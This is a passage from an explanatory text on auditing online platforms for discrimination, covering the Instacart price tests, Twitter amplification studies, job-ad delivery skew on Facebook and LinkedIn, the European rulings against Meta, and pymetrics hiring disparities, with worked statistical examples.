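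In *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) had 99 people run a browser extension for nine days. The extension made 88 YouTube searches about the 2020 US presidential election. It also opened 45 videos and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation five times from each. Fifteen of the videos supported false claims of election fraud, 15 opposed them and 15 were neutral. The extension ran each step at the same time in an ordinary window signed in to the participant's account and in an incognito window on the same computer, which served as the control because it gave YouTube no account history.

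Search results hardly differed between the two windows, but the "up next" trails differed a lot. Trails that began with a video supporting the fraud claims contained more misinformation than the others, although still only a small amount. Each participant's account opened all three kinds of video, so differences between participants can't explain this.

The two-window method would suit an audit of a job site. Suppose women see an average of 4.0 well-paid jobs per page when signed in and 5.0 in an incognito window, while men see 5.5 and 5.0. Women would then see one fewer well-paid job per page when signed in, and men half a job more. Each person's two windows share a computer, a connection and a town, so differences between local job markets don't affect the comparison. The auditor still can't tell whether the women's declared sex or their past clicks caused the difference. Measuring random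 variation would also require a second incognito window.

### The same basket at the same moment

Prices can change by the hour, so participants in a price audit have to shop at the same time. In September 2025, the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran such an audit with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. They tested Instacart, which delivers groceries from many supermarket chains. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes four tests by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, each covering a different Safeway or Target store.

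The organisers guided everyone through adding the same 18 to 20 items to a basket. At the end of the hour, the shoppers took screenshots of the prices and filled in a survey about themselves, without buying anything. In all, 437 people sent in data. The researchers discarded incomplete and incorrect submissions, which left 193.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

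| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices, so noise is a poor explanation for these gaps. In Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, and the shoppers with the highest total had all seen the same price for every item. The conference-room test gave similar results to the video calls, so the shoppers' locations don't explain the gaps either.

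The report says basket totals varied by about 7% on average and estimates that this could cost a household of four $1,200 a year. Judging by the totals, the $1,200 is the difference between always getting the highest price and always getting the lowest. In North Canton, almost 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart, and the average shopper would have paid only about 2% more than the minimum. In Seattle, however, 92% got a total above the minimum.

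Instacart replied that ten retail partners were running such price tests. It said it had assigned customers to the tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. The researchers' data fit this explanation. They had compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant.

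Instacart stopped the tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out. It announced that two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test different discounts on different customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). It had already said that food brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide whom to offer discounts. An auditor looking for discrimination on Instacart would now do better to record discounts than shelf prices.

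In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its algorithmic pricing. On 28 October the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered nine companies to supply information on personalised pricing. Instacart, Uber, Walmart and Delta are among them, as James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The companies have 45 days to document the inputs and procedures they use to set prices. This information could settle whether Instacart used personal data, which the shoppers' screenshots could not show.

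### Why different prices are not yet discrimination

Suppose a site charges each customer either $4.00 or $4.80 for the same eggs, chosen by a coin toss. An auditor recruits 200 women and 200 men and finds that about half of them would pay 20% more than the other half. The price difference may be scandalous, but the site is treating women and men alike, because both have the same chance of being charged the higher price.

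The women's average and the men's average will still differ a little, because the coin won't split each group exactly in half. The standard error of the difference, in cents, is

SE = √(40²/200 + 40²/200) = √16 = 4

In about 95% of such audits, the averages would be within 8 cents of each other. If the women's average were 6 cents higher, the auditor would have no reason to suspect that the site used gender.

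Now suppose a second site charges the higher price to 60% of women and 40% of men. Half its customers still pay $4.00 and half pay $4.80, so the overall spread of prices is the same as on the first site. Auditors can distinguish the two sites only by comparing the groups, which shows that women on the second site pay 16 cents more on average, a difference of four standard errors.

Comparing prices between groups takes far more people than showing that prices vary. Two shoppers can be enough to show that a site has two prices for eggs. In an audit of 193 people, about half of them women, the standard error would be nearly 6 cents, so the audit would probably detect the 16-cent gap but usually miss one of 8 cents. If only 20 of the 193 were Black, the standard error for comparing them with everyone else would be over 9 cents, and the audit would probably miss even a 16-cent gap. The lack of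 significant differences in the Instacart study therefore makes a large gap between men and women unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against smaller gaps or gaps affecting smaller groups.

Having 20 items in each basket adds little information about who gets high prices, because a shopper's price group largely determined the price of every item. An auditor should therefore count each shopper, not each item, as one observation.

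Everyone in each Instacart test shopped at the same store, so this design would not have shown whether Instacart ran more price tests, or steeper ones, at stores in Black neighbourhoods.

### Donated feeds

Data donation shows what people get when they use a platform as usual, whereas set tasks show what they would get if they did what the auditor asked. But donated data leaves the auditor with no obvious comparison, because no two people do the same things.

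*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared each person's feed with everything the accounts they followed had posted. A browser extension recorded the tweets on the participants' screens, and the researchers collected the rest from Twitter. The main analysis covers 463 people who used Twitter on a computer in March and early April 2023.

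They measured how strongly Twitter amplified a group of accounts, G, among those a person follows:

a(G) = (share of G's tweets that the person saw ÷ share of all followed accounts' tweets that the person saw − 1) × 100%

Suppose the accounts a person follows posted 1,000 tweets, and 100 of them (10%) appeared on the person's screen. Women wrote 400 of the 1,000, and 60 of those (15%) appeared. The amplification of women is then 15/10 − 1, or 50%. A value of zero would mean that women's tweets made up the same share of the feed as of all the tweets that could have appeared there.

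Bouchaud and colleagues used the measure for politics. The table shows how much Twitter amplified accounts whose politics matched the participant's.

| Participants | Number | Amplification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 51 | +22% | 5% to 43% |
| Left and centre left | 92 | +21% | 11% to 33% |
| Centre right | 33 | −24% | −44% to −3% |

Left-leaning participants saw more from their own side. Centre-right participants saw less from theirs, but 88% more from accounts further to the right (interval 31% to 168%). Too few far-right people volunteered for the researchers to draw any conclusions about them.

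Some of this amplification may have nothing to do with ranking. A person who opens Twitter only at breakfast will mostly see tweets posted overnight, even in a feed that shows the newest tweets first. If that person's right-wing friends tweet late at night and the left-wing ones at lunchtime, the measure will show Twitter amplifying the right.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected two feeds from each participant at the same moment in February 2023. A browser extension saved the top of the person's ranked feed, hiding it from view while it did so, and the researchers got the newest-first version from Twitter. Because the two feeds were collected together, the hours at which people use Twitter can't explain a difference between them. People's tastes still can, because Twitter ranks posts partly by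 what it has learned about each user's preferences. The feeds are also snapshots taken on request rather than records of ordinary use.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data from 806 Americans to find out which accounts gained from the ranking. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, gained the most. Of the 376 participants in the main comparison, 94 saw him in the newest-first feed and 179 in the ranked one.

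The study compares groups by politics, but the data also include each participant's race, gender, age and income. The same method could test whether ranking changes women's feeds differently from men's, for example by showing one group fewer job posts. Testing job ads would require new data, because Milli and colleagues left out all advertising.

### Who volunteers

The participants in these audits were not typical users. Bouchaud and colleagues recruited theirs through newspaper articles, radio programmes and ads on Twitter, and promised each a report on the political diversity of their feed. Many of the Instacart shoppers were Consumer Reports members who had joined earlier projects. An interviewee in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* said that only auditing enthusiasts will agree to install a plug-in. AlgorithmWatch adds that auditors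 need to know who a platform's users are to build a representative sample, and only the platforms have that information.

Weighting can partly correct for differences between the volunteers and the site's users. Suppose half the women on a job site are under 40, but 160 of an auditor's 200 female volunteers are. The younger volunteers see an average of 6 well-paid jobs and the older ones 3, so the unweighted average is 5.4. The auditor gives each younger woman a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older woman a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted average is 4.5.

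The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now relies heavily on 40 people. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(160 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5)² / (160 × 0.625² + 40 × 2.5²) = 200² / 312.5 = 128

So the 200 volunteers provide about as much information as 128 women drawn at random.

The auditor also has to know that half the site's female users are under 40. The site is unlikely to publish this figure, so it would probably have to come from a general survey of internet use. Weighting by age also only helps if the older volunteers resemble other older women on the site. If people who install audit extensions also block trackers, the site will have less data on them than on other users of the same age, and weighting by age won't correct for that. Weighting also can't make up for a group that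 hardly took part, such as the far right in the Twitter audit.

Efstratiou and colleagues' sample had a different imbalance, with 618 left-leaning participants and 188 right-leaning ones. They paired each right-leaning person with the most similar left-leaning one, based on race, gender, age, education, income and reasons for using Twitter, and set aside the other 430 left-leaning participants. Matching makes the two groups more alike, so income or age is less likely to explain a difference between them, but it doesn't make either group representative. The results still describe people from an online survey panel. The full sample gave largely the same results as the matched one.

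When one group is a small part of the population, an auditor can make the comparison more precise by recruiting extra members of that group. In the eggs example, 400 people recruited from a population that is 10% Black will include about 40 Black shoppers, giving a standard error of 6.7 cents. Recruiting 200 Black shoppers and 200 others instead lowers it to 4 cents, which would take more than 1,100 people at the original proportions. The auditor can then weight the groups back to their real proportions for any figure meant to describe all customers.

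### Traits tangled with behaviour

Even in a representative sample, women and men will differ in their careers, searches and past clicks. An auditor can remove one of these differences by having everyone run the same search, and can adjust for others in the analysis. But adjusting for past clicks, like cloning an account's history, can hide a gap that the site itself created.

Such results are hard to interpret. In the Twitter data, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and what kind of verification badge it had. The researchers conclude that Twitter probably wasn't rewarding these accounts for their politics as such. That is reasonable, but right-leaning accounts still got more exposure overall, and attention from the platform's owner isn't obviously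 neutral.

### Dropout, privacy and phones

More than half of the 437 people who sent in Instacart data were not included in the analysis. Some didn't want to create an account, some struggled with the screenshots, and others picked the wrong size of cereal or the wrong store. If Instacart set prices at random, this did little harm, because the people who dropped out would have had the same mix of prices as those who stayed. But if it had charged older people more, and older people had more trouble with the screenshots, dropout would have made the price gap harder to detect.

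Long data donation projects lose participants. By January 2024, people had installed the extension from the Twitter audit 2,258 times, but only 739 users had been active on Twitter with it, according to *Auditing the audits*. Dropout distorts the findings most when it depends on what participants see. If women who are shown poor jobs stop using a job site, the women still donating data will be those who were shown better ones. Auditors can at least report dropout separately for each group and compare the early results of people who left with those of people who stayed.

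Privacy affects who takes part and what an auditor can collect. A record of someone's feed can reveal their health, religion or sexuality, and people with the most to hide may be the least willing to share it, even when a platform might treat them worst. A feed also contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Milli and colleagues collected only public tweets, and Hannak and colleagues removed identifying information from their data. Running searches set by the auditor is less intrusive than donating a feed, because the auditor needs to record only the results of those searches.

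Browser extensions on computers miss what happens in phone apps. In the shopping audit, for example, Travelocity and Home Depot both treated phone users differently, but the researchers discovered this only through their fake accounts, because none of the real participants had used a phone. Phone use also varies with age and income, so an audit limited to computers may leave out more people from some groups than from others.

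Screenshots work on any device, so people in the Instacart conference room could take part on their phones, but they take a lot of work for both participants and researchers. In Europe, people can also request their own data from a platform and share it with researchers. Those files cover phone use, but a list of the videos someone watched doesn't show everything the platform offered them. Platforms sometimes act against extensions, which is another reason not to depend on extensions alone.

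### Combining real accounts with sock puppets

Real accounts are better than sock puppets for finding out what people experience, but worse for finding out why. Hannak and colleagues used real accounts first, then sock puppets. Other researchers have replayed real viewing histories through bots or used donated records to decide how long a puppet's session should be.

Users can also supply the hypotheses. In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tool for people who suspect that a personal trait affects the ads they see, such as women who think they get jewellery ads because of their gender. A language model writes several versions of an invented person, each with a browsing history, that differ mainly in the suspected trait. The tool loads each version into a browser, visits real websites and collects the ads. The language model then rates each ad by the sort of person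 it seems to be aimed at.

In a trial, 15 people used the tool and said it helped them check their suspicions. This is evidence that people find it usable, but not that their conclusions were right. The versions differ "mainly" in one trait, so the model may also have changed other things, such as giving the female version different hobbies. A user who saw more jewellery ads with that version would also need to run several copies of each version to know whether the difference was larger than random variation. The tool would be most useful for collecting suspicions that a larger audit could test.

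An audit that combined real accounts with sock puppets could have tested Instacart's claim that its prices were random. Suppose 200 shoppers each fill the same basket twice at the same moment, once on their own account and once on a new account that the auditor set up in a separate browser. Suppose also that the basket has two possible total prices, which are equally common. If Instacart assigns them at random to each account, the two accounts will show different prices for about 100 of the shoppers, and the shopper's own account will have the higher price in about 50 of those cases. If the shopper's own account has the higher price in 70 of 100 cases, the auditor can be confident that something about established accounts raises the price, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 audits. Sock puppets could then vary order history, delivery address and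 other features one at a time to find out which of them raises the price.

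## From a measured difference to a finding of discrimination

An audit can find a real difference between groups without showing that the platform discriminated. An advertiser or other users may have caused the difference, there may be a legitimate reason for it, or it may be lawful. In the AdFisher experiment, Google showed simulated men more ads for highly paid jobs than simulated women, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible.

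Responsibility is hard to assign in advertising because several parties affect who sees an ad. The advertiser writes it, picks a target audience and sets a budget. The platform then runs an auction for each space on a page, usually favouring ads it expects the user to click, based on users' past clicks. Rival advertisers' bids also affect who wins.

### Who caused the arrest ads?

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney searched for a set of names on both Google and the Reuters news site, which carried Google's ads. The ads suggesting an arrest record all came from one company, Instant Checkmate, which sells public records.

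| Site | Ads for Black-sounding names | Share suggesting an arrest | Ads for white-sounding names | Share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 488 | 60% | 638 | 48% |
| Google | 366 | 92% | 66 | 80% |

The percentages cover only searches that produced an Instant Checkmate ad, so they leave out a larger gap. On Google, the company's ads appeared more than five times as often for Black-sounding names, even though Sweeney had searched for more white-sounding ones.

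The simplest explanation is that Instant Checkmate wrote more arrest ads for Black-sounding names. Its founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If that's true, the difference in wording arose after Google received the ads. Google let advertisers submit several versions of an ad, showed them equally often at first, and then favoured whichever got the most clicks. People may have clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black.

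Even a slight bias in clicks could have a large effect. Suppose 1.1% of people click on the arrest version beside a Black-sounding name and 1.0% click on the neutral version, with the figures reversed for white-sounding names. A system that always settles on the version with the higher click rate would show arrest ads for every Black-sounding name and no white-sounding one. Google's system may not have gone that far, but it would still have shown arrest ads more often for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

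The difference may have arisen without any bias in the clicks. Lambrecht and Tucker (2020), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, point out that an algorithm gets less feedback about rarer groups, which can lead to uneven results. Suppose Google shows each version of an ad 500 times before dropping the less popular one, and the arrest version is less popular for every group of names. A group with 10,000 searches would get the arrest ad 5% of the time, but a group with only 1,000 searches would get it half the time.

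Sweeney couldn't settle the matter without Instant Checkmate's instructions to Google and Google's click records.

### The price of reaching women

Auditors can rule out the advertiser's choices as the cause of a difference by buying the ads themselves, because they then know exactly what the advertiser asked for. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it, and they traced the gap to price. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, and their bids raise the cost of showing ads to them.

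Suppose it costs 1 cent to show an ad for scientific careers to a man and 2 cents to show it to a woman. A budget of $100 buys 10,000 views by men or 5,000 by women, so an algorithm that maximizes views will show the ad to men for as long as it can, even if it has no information about who suits a scientific career.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this explanation by running the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This fits the price explanation, because an ad with a larger budget can win more of the expensive auctions.

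It's hard to blame anyone in particular for a gap like this. A cosmetics company that bids for young women has done nothing wrong, and the careers advertiser asked for a neutral audience. But only the platform can see the whole auction and correct the result, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for correcting it.

### Pictures that nobody could see

Price can't explain everything that Ali and colleagues found. They ran ads for 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Men made up over 90% of the audience for lumber jobs, while women made up 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs in the most extreme case. If the only cause had been that women cost more to reach, both audiences should have leaned towards men. The audience was also over 70% white for the lumber ads and over 75% Black for the janitor ads.

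The ads' content must therefore have mattered. Facebook could have predicted who would be interested, or it could have shown the ads to everyone at first and then to the kinds of people who clicked. To find out which, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but the image data remained in the file.

When the researchers targeted all American adults, the invisible masculine pictures reached an audience about 60% male, and the invisible feminine ones an audience about 45% male. The visible versions gave much the same results. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the images and predicted who would like them.

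This makes Facebook's system a cause of the difference, whatever the advertiser wanted. Users may also be partly responsible, because the software had probably learned its predictions from what earlier users clicked.

### Separating qualifications from bias

Facebook could still defend the lumber ads by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the work. US law allows employers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. To test that defence, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs with similar required qualifications at employers with very different proportions of women.

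| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: women may hold as few as 14% of technical jobs | Netflix: women hold 35% of technical jobs |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers |

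The two ads in each pair ran at the same time and targeted the same people, roughly half of them women. The researchers didn't know what share of the qualified people online then were women, but it was the same for both ads. So if a platform delivered ads based only on qualifications, women should make up about the same share of both audiences.

To check whether the shares differ by more than chance, the researchers calculated

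Z = (f₁ − f₂) / √[f(1 − f)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where f₁ and f₂ are women's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audiences' sizes, and f is women's share of both combined. A Z-score further from zero than 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In one run on LinkedIn, the Instacart ad reached 232 women and 194 men whose gender the researchers could infer, and the Domino's ad reached 233 women and 241 men. Women's shares were 54.5% and 49.2%, so

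Z = 0.053 / 0.033 = 1.6

and the difference was not significant.

The researchers ran each pair three times on each platform. On Facebook, all nine differences were significant. Domino's ads went to relatively more men than Instacart's, and Netflix's went to relatively more women than Nvidia's, in line with the gender makeup of the companies' workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine was significant, and only barely (Z = 2.15). With nine tests, there is about a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if LinkedIn treats the ads in each pair alike.

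The LinkedIn result doesn't show that its system is neutral. In the run above, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two driver ads goes from −1 to 12 percentage points. LinkedIn also hid the location of over 40% of those ads' viewers, and the researchers needed locations to infer gender.

The Facebook result rules out qualifications as an explanation if the jobs in each pair require the same ones. That's easy to accept for delivery drivers, but less so for engineers at a chip designer and a streaming service. The result doesn't rule out that women were more interested in working for Instacart and that Facebook predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues would still count that as discrimination, because interest is not a qualification. This seems right for job ads, since a woman who would have applied to Domino's loses the chance because of what other women tend to click,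 but it is a judgment about fairness that the audit's data can't settle.

The advertiser's choice of goal also affected the gaps. The researchers had first asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, such as by applying. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed but stayed significant in at least two of the three runs for every type of job. An employer that asks for likely applicants may therefore be making the skew worse, but Facebook's system produces a skew even when the employer asks for the widest reach.

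### What the Dutch and French equality bodies decided

The evidence that led to official findings against Meta, Facebook's owner, was much simpler. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job ads on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for ads for stereotypically female ones, such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

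Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights foundation Clara Wichmann took the matter to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact.

The ads were for very different jobs, so we can't tell from the figures alone whether the skew came from bias or from differences in qualifications. The institute still treated the skew as enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use gender data, but didn't refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute also thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

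This approach largely avoids the question that Sweeney couldn't answer. If a company has to monitor a system it controls, it can be responsible for a skewed result even if users' clicks produced it. That's reasonable, because only Meta can see the click data and the code. Meta has said it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this doesn't answer a complaint about how its own system chooses the audience.

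France's rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). According to a longer version of the story on LexisNexis, the watchdog recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. In November, Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

The Dutch opinion isn't legally binding and the French decision is a recommendation, so neither forces Meta to change its system. But Meta would struggle to argue that it can't reduce the skew, because it already adjusts the audiences of housing ads in the United States.

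The same evidence might be less effective in an American court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in employment, including in job advertising, but Imana and colleagues say it's unclear whether the law covers advertising platforms. Another law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for content that others supply, but it may not protect them from liability for a skew that their own algorithms create. A 2025 executive order also challenged disparate-impact liability.

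### Fair in total, unfair job by job

Auditors also have to choose which decisions to count together. In the X audit, opposite effects on different personas might have cancelled out in the average. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found racial disparities that disappeared when they combined the results for different jobs.

They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its own database. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers from December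 2018 to December 2022.

American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to decide when a hiring process deserves scrutiny. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests "adverse impact" if the difference is also statistically significant.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the company passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and corrected for running many tests, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants.

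The positions that failed received 26% of all Black applicants' applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the same rate as the most-recommended group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

An invented example shows how the total can hide this:

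| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Three other jobs | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Total | 240 of 400 | 222 of 400 | 0.93 |

The other jobs dilute the finance job's disparity until the total passes the adverse-impact test. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, instead attributes this to a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs cancelling out one that disfavours them for finance jobs. This may have contributed, but only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so dilution probably matters more.

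Testing each position is the better method because people apply for particular jobs. A Black applicant rejected by the finance model is not helped by the fairness of the other three. The choice of method matters in New York City, where employers need a bias audit before using such tools. Bommasani and colleagues say that the city's guidance appears to let vendors pool data from many employers, which could allow a tool to pass even if it would fail for individual positions.

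Failing the four-fifths test doesn't make a hiring process illegal. An employer can argue that the process selects people who do the job well, and a challenger can respond that a less discriminatory method would work as well. The researchers had no data on how well anyone performed, so they couldn't judge either argument. Most applicants also hadn't stated their race, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test.

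### Why matched applicants would have missed it

A matched audit of pymetrics would almost certainly have found no difference between testers. Its models score only how people play the games, so a Black tester and a white tester who played identically would always get the same score, even from the models that recommended far fewer Black applicants than white ones.

The disparity comes from differences in how the groups play, on average, and from how much weight each model gives to those differences. Matching removes the first of these by design. Let r(g, x) be the chance that the system recommends someone from group g with characteristics x. The gap between men and women is then

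E[r(man, X) | men] − E[r(woman, X) | women]

where each average uses the characteristics that men or women really have. It splits into two parts:

Direct part: E[r(man, X) − r(woman, X) | women]

Indirect part: E[r(man, X) | men] − E[r(man, X) | women]

The direct part is how much better women would do if the system treated them as men and nothing else about them changed. A matched audit can estimate it if its profiles resemble real women. The indirect part comes from differences between men's and women's characteristics, and matching the accounts sets it to zero.

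Suppose a job site recommends 60% of men with unbroken careers and 30% of men with an employment gap, with both rates two percentage points lower for women. One man in ten has an employment gap, compared with three women in ten. The site recommends 57% of men (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30) and 49% of women (0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 28). A matched audit would detect the two-point penalty but miss the other six points of the difference, which come from the rule about employment gaps.

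Applicant records include both parts, so they can reveal disparate impact even if a system never uses sex or race. But the two parts are hard to separate using records. An auditor with only the 57% and 49% figures couldn't tell whether the site penalised women directly. Records are also much harder to get, since pymetrics had to agree to share them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same.

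### How large is the harm?

The result of the four-fifths rule can change greatly depending on which outcome the auditor counts. Sweeney applied it to the share of ads that didn't suggest an arrest. On Google, that share was 8% for Black-sounding names and 20% for white-sounding ones, a ratio of 0.40, well below the 0.80 threshold. If she had compared the shares that did suggest an arrest, the ratio would have been 80/92, or 0.87, which is above the threshold. The gap is about 11 percentage points either way. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting both groups' rates.

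Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a difference either. In the Facebook audit, the sales ads had Z-scores of 11 or more. If women are about half of the audience, a score of 11 could come from a gap of 25 percentage points with 1,000 viewers per ad, or a gap of 8 points with 10,000 viewers per ad.

The harm also depends on what happens next. A woman who doesn't see an ad for a driving job may still find the job some other way, but if a screening model rejects an applicant, a person will probably never look at the application. An arrest ad does the most damage when an employer or landlord searches for the name. The ad audits measured who saw the ads or which ads appeared, not how many people lost a job or a home as a result.

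Small disadvantages can also add up when many employers use the same vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same check on data from Kline and colleagues' study of 108 companies and found no such excess. In a simulation with the pymetrics models, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

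### Can an auditor change only race?

Matched audits assume that an auditor can change a person's race and keep everything else the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, disguises himself as a white man to find out how white people treat each other.

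Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, made up partly of the neighbourhoods, schools and histories that a matched audit tries to hold constant, and of what other people take them to mean. An audit therefore can't hold these constant and swap race as if it were a surface feature. She concludes that we can't call an action racial discrimination without an account of what race is in that society and why the action is wrong, and no experiment can provide one.

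The usual reply is that audits don't need to change anyone's race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose studying the effect of the race that a decision-maker *perceives*, which an experimenter can change. The reply works better for software, because an auditor can change one field on a form and leave the rest alone. When Italian insurers charged more for an otherwise identical driver born in Ghana, the birthplace field caused the increase, regardless of how one defines race or ethnicity.

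The objection doesn't undermine that causal finding, which is all an auditor needs if the rule bars insurers from using birthplace. The objection is stronger against claims that an audit has measured the effect of race as a whole, or that finding no difference means there is no discrimination.

Suppose hiring software marks down graduates of historically Black universities. An auditor who gives the Black and white applicants the same university will find no difference, while one who gives each applicant a university typical of their group will find a gap. Both audits measure the software's response correctly. To know which one measures racial discrimination, we must decide whether an applicant's university is a qualification that the auditor should hold constant or part of how race works in America.

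Using applicant records doesn't avoid this problem, because the analyst must still decide what to adjust for. If Bommasani and colleagues had compared only Black and white applicants who played the games identically, the racial gap would have vanished at every position. That comparison would be fair if the games measured how well people do the job, but the researchers had no evidence on whether the games did.

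## Platform countermeasures, legal limits and research ethics

Most platforms forbid fake accounts and automated browsing, and many remove the accounts they catch. TikTok banned 20 of the accounts in Mosnar and colleagues' audit, and about a quarter of the accounts planned for the audit of X never passed verification. Losing accounts makes an audit less precise and can also bias the result, because the remaining accounts may differ from the lost ones.

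Suppose a job site ignores gender when it chooses which jobs to show. An auditor runs 100 male and 100 female accounts. Half of each group click a lot and see six well-paid jobs per page, and the other half click little and see four. The table shows what happens if the site then bans some of the accounts.

| Accounts banned | Average for remaining men | Average for remaining women | Apparent gap |
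|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 10 busy men and 40 busy women | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 40 quiet men and 40 busy women | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The last row has the largest false gap, even though both groups lost the same number of accounts. Auditors therefore can't rule out bias by showing that the losses were equal. A permutation test on the surviving accounts doesn't help either, because an account's gender affected whether it survived.

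Random assignment should spread suspicious-looking phone numbers evenly across the groups. It can't prevent uneven bans if the treatment itself, such as a foreign location or an unusual name, makes an account look suspicious. In that case the bans are themselves a finding, since real people with those names or locations may be losing their accounts too.

The auditor can work out how much the missing accounts could change the result. In the second row, suppose the auditor knows only that every account sees between four and six well-paid jobs. If all the missing women would have seen six and all the missing men four, women would be ahead by 0.2 jobs. In the opposite case, men would be ahead by 0.8. The range includes zero, so the audit hasn't shown a gap. It's better to avoid the problem by taking the main measurement before the site has banned any accounts.

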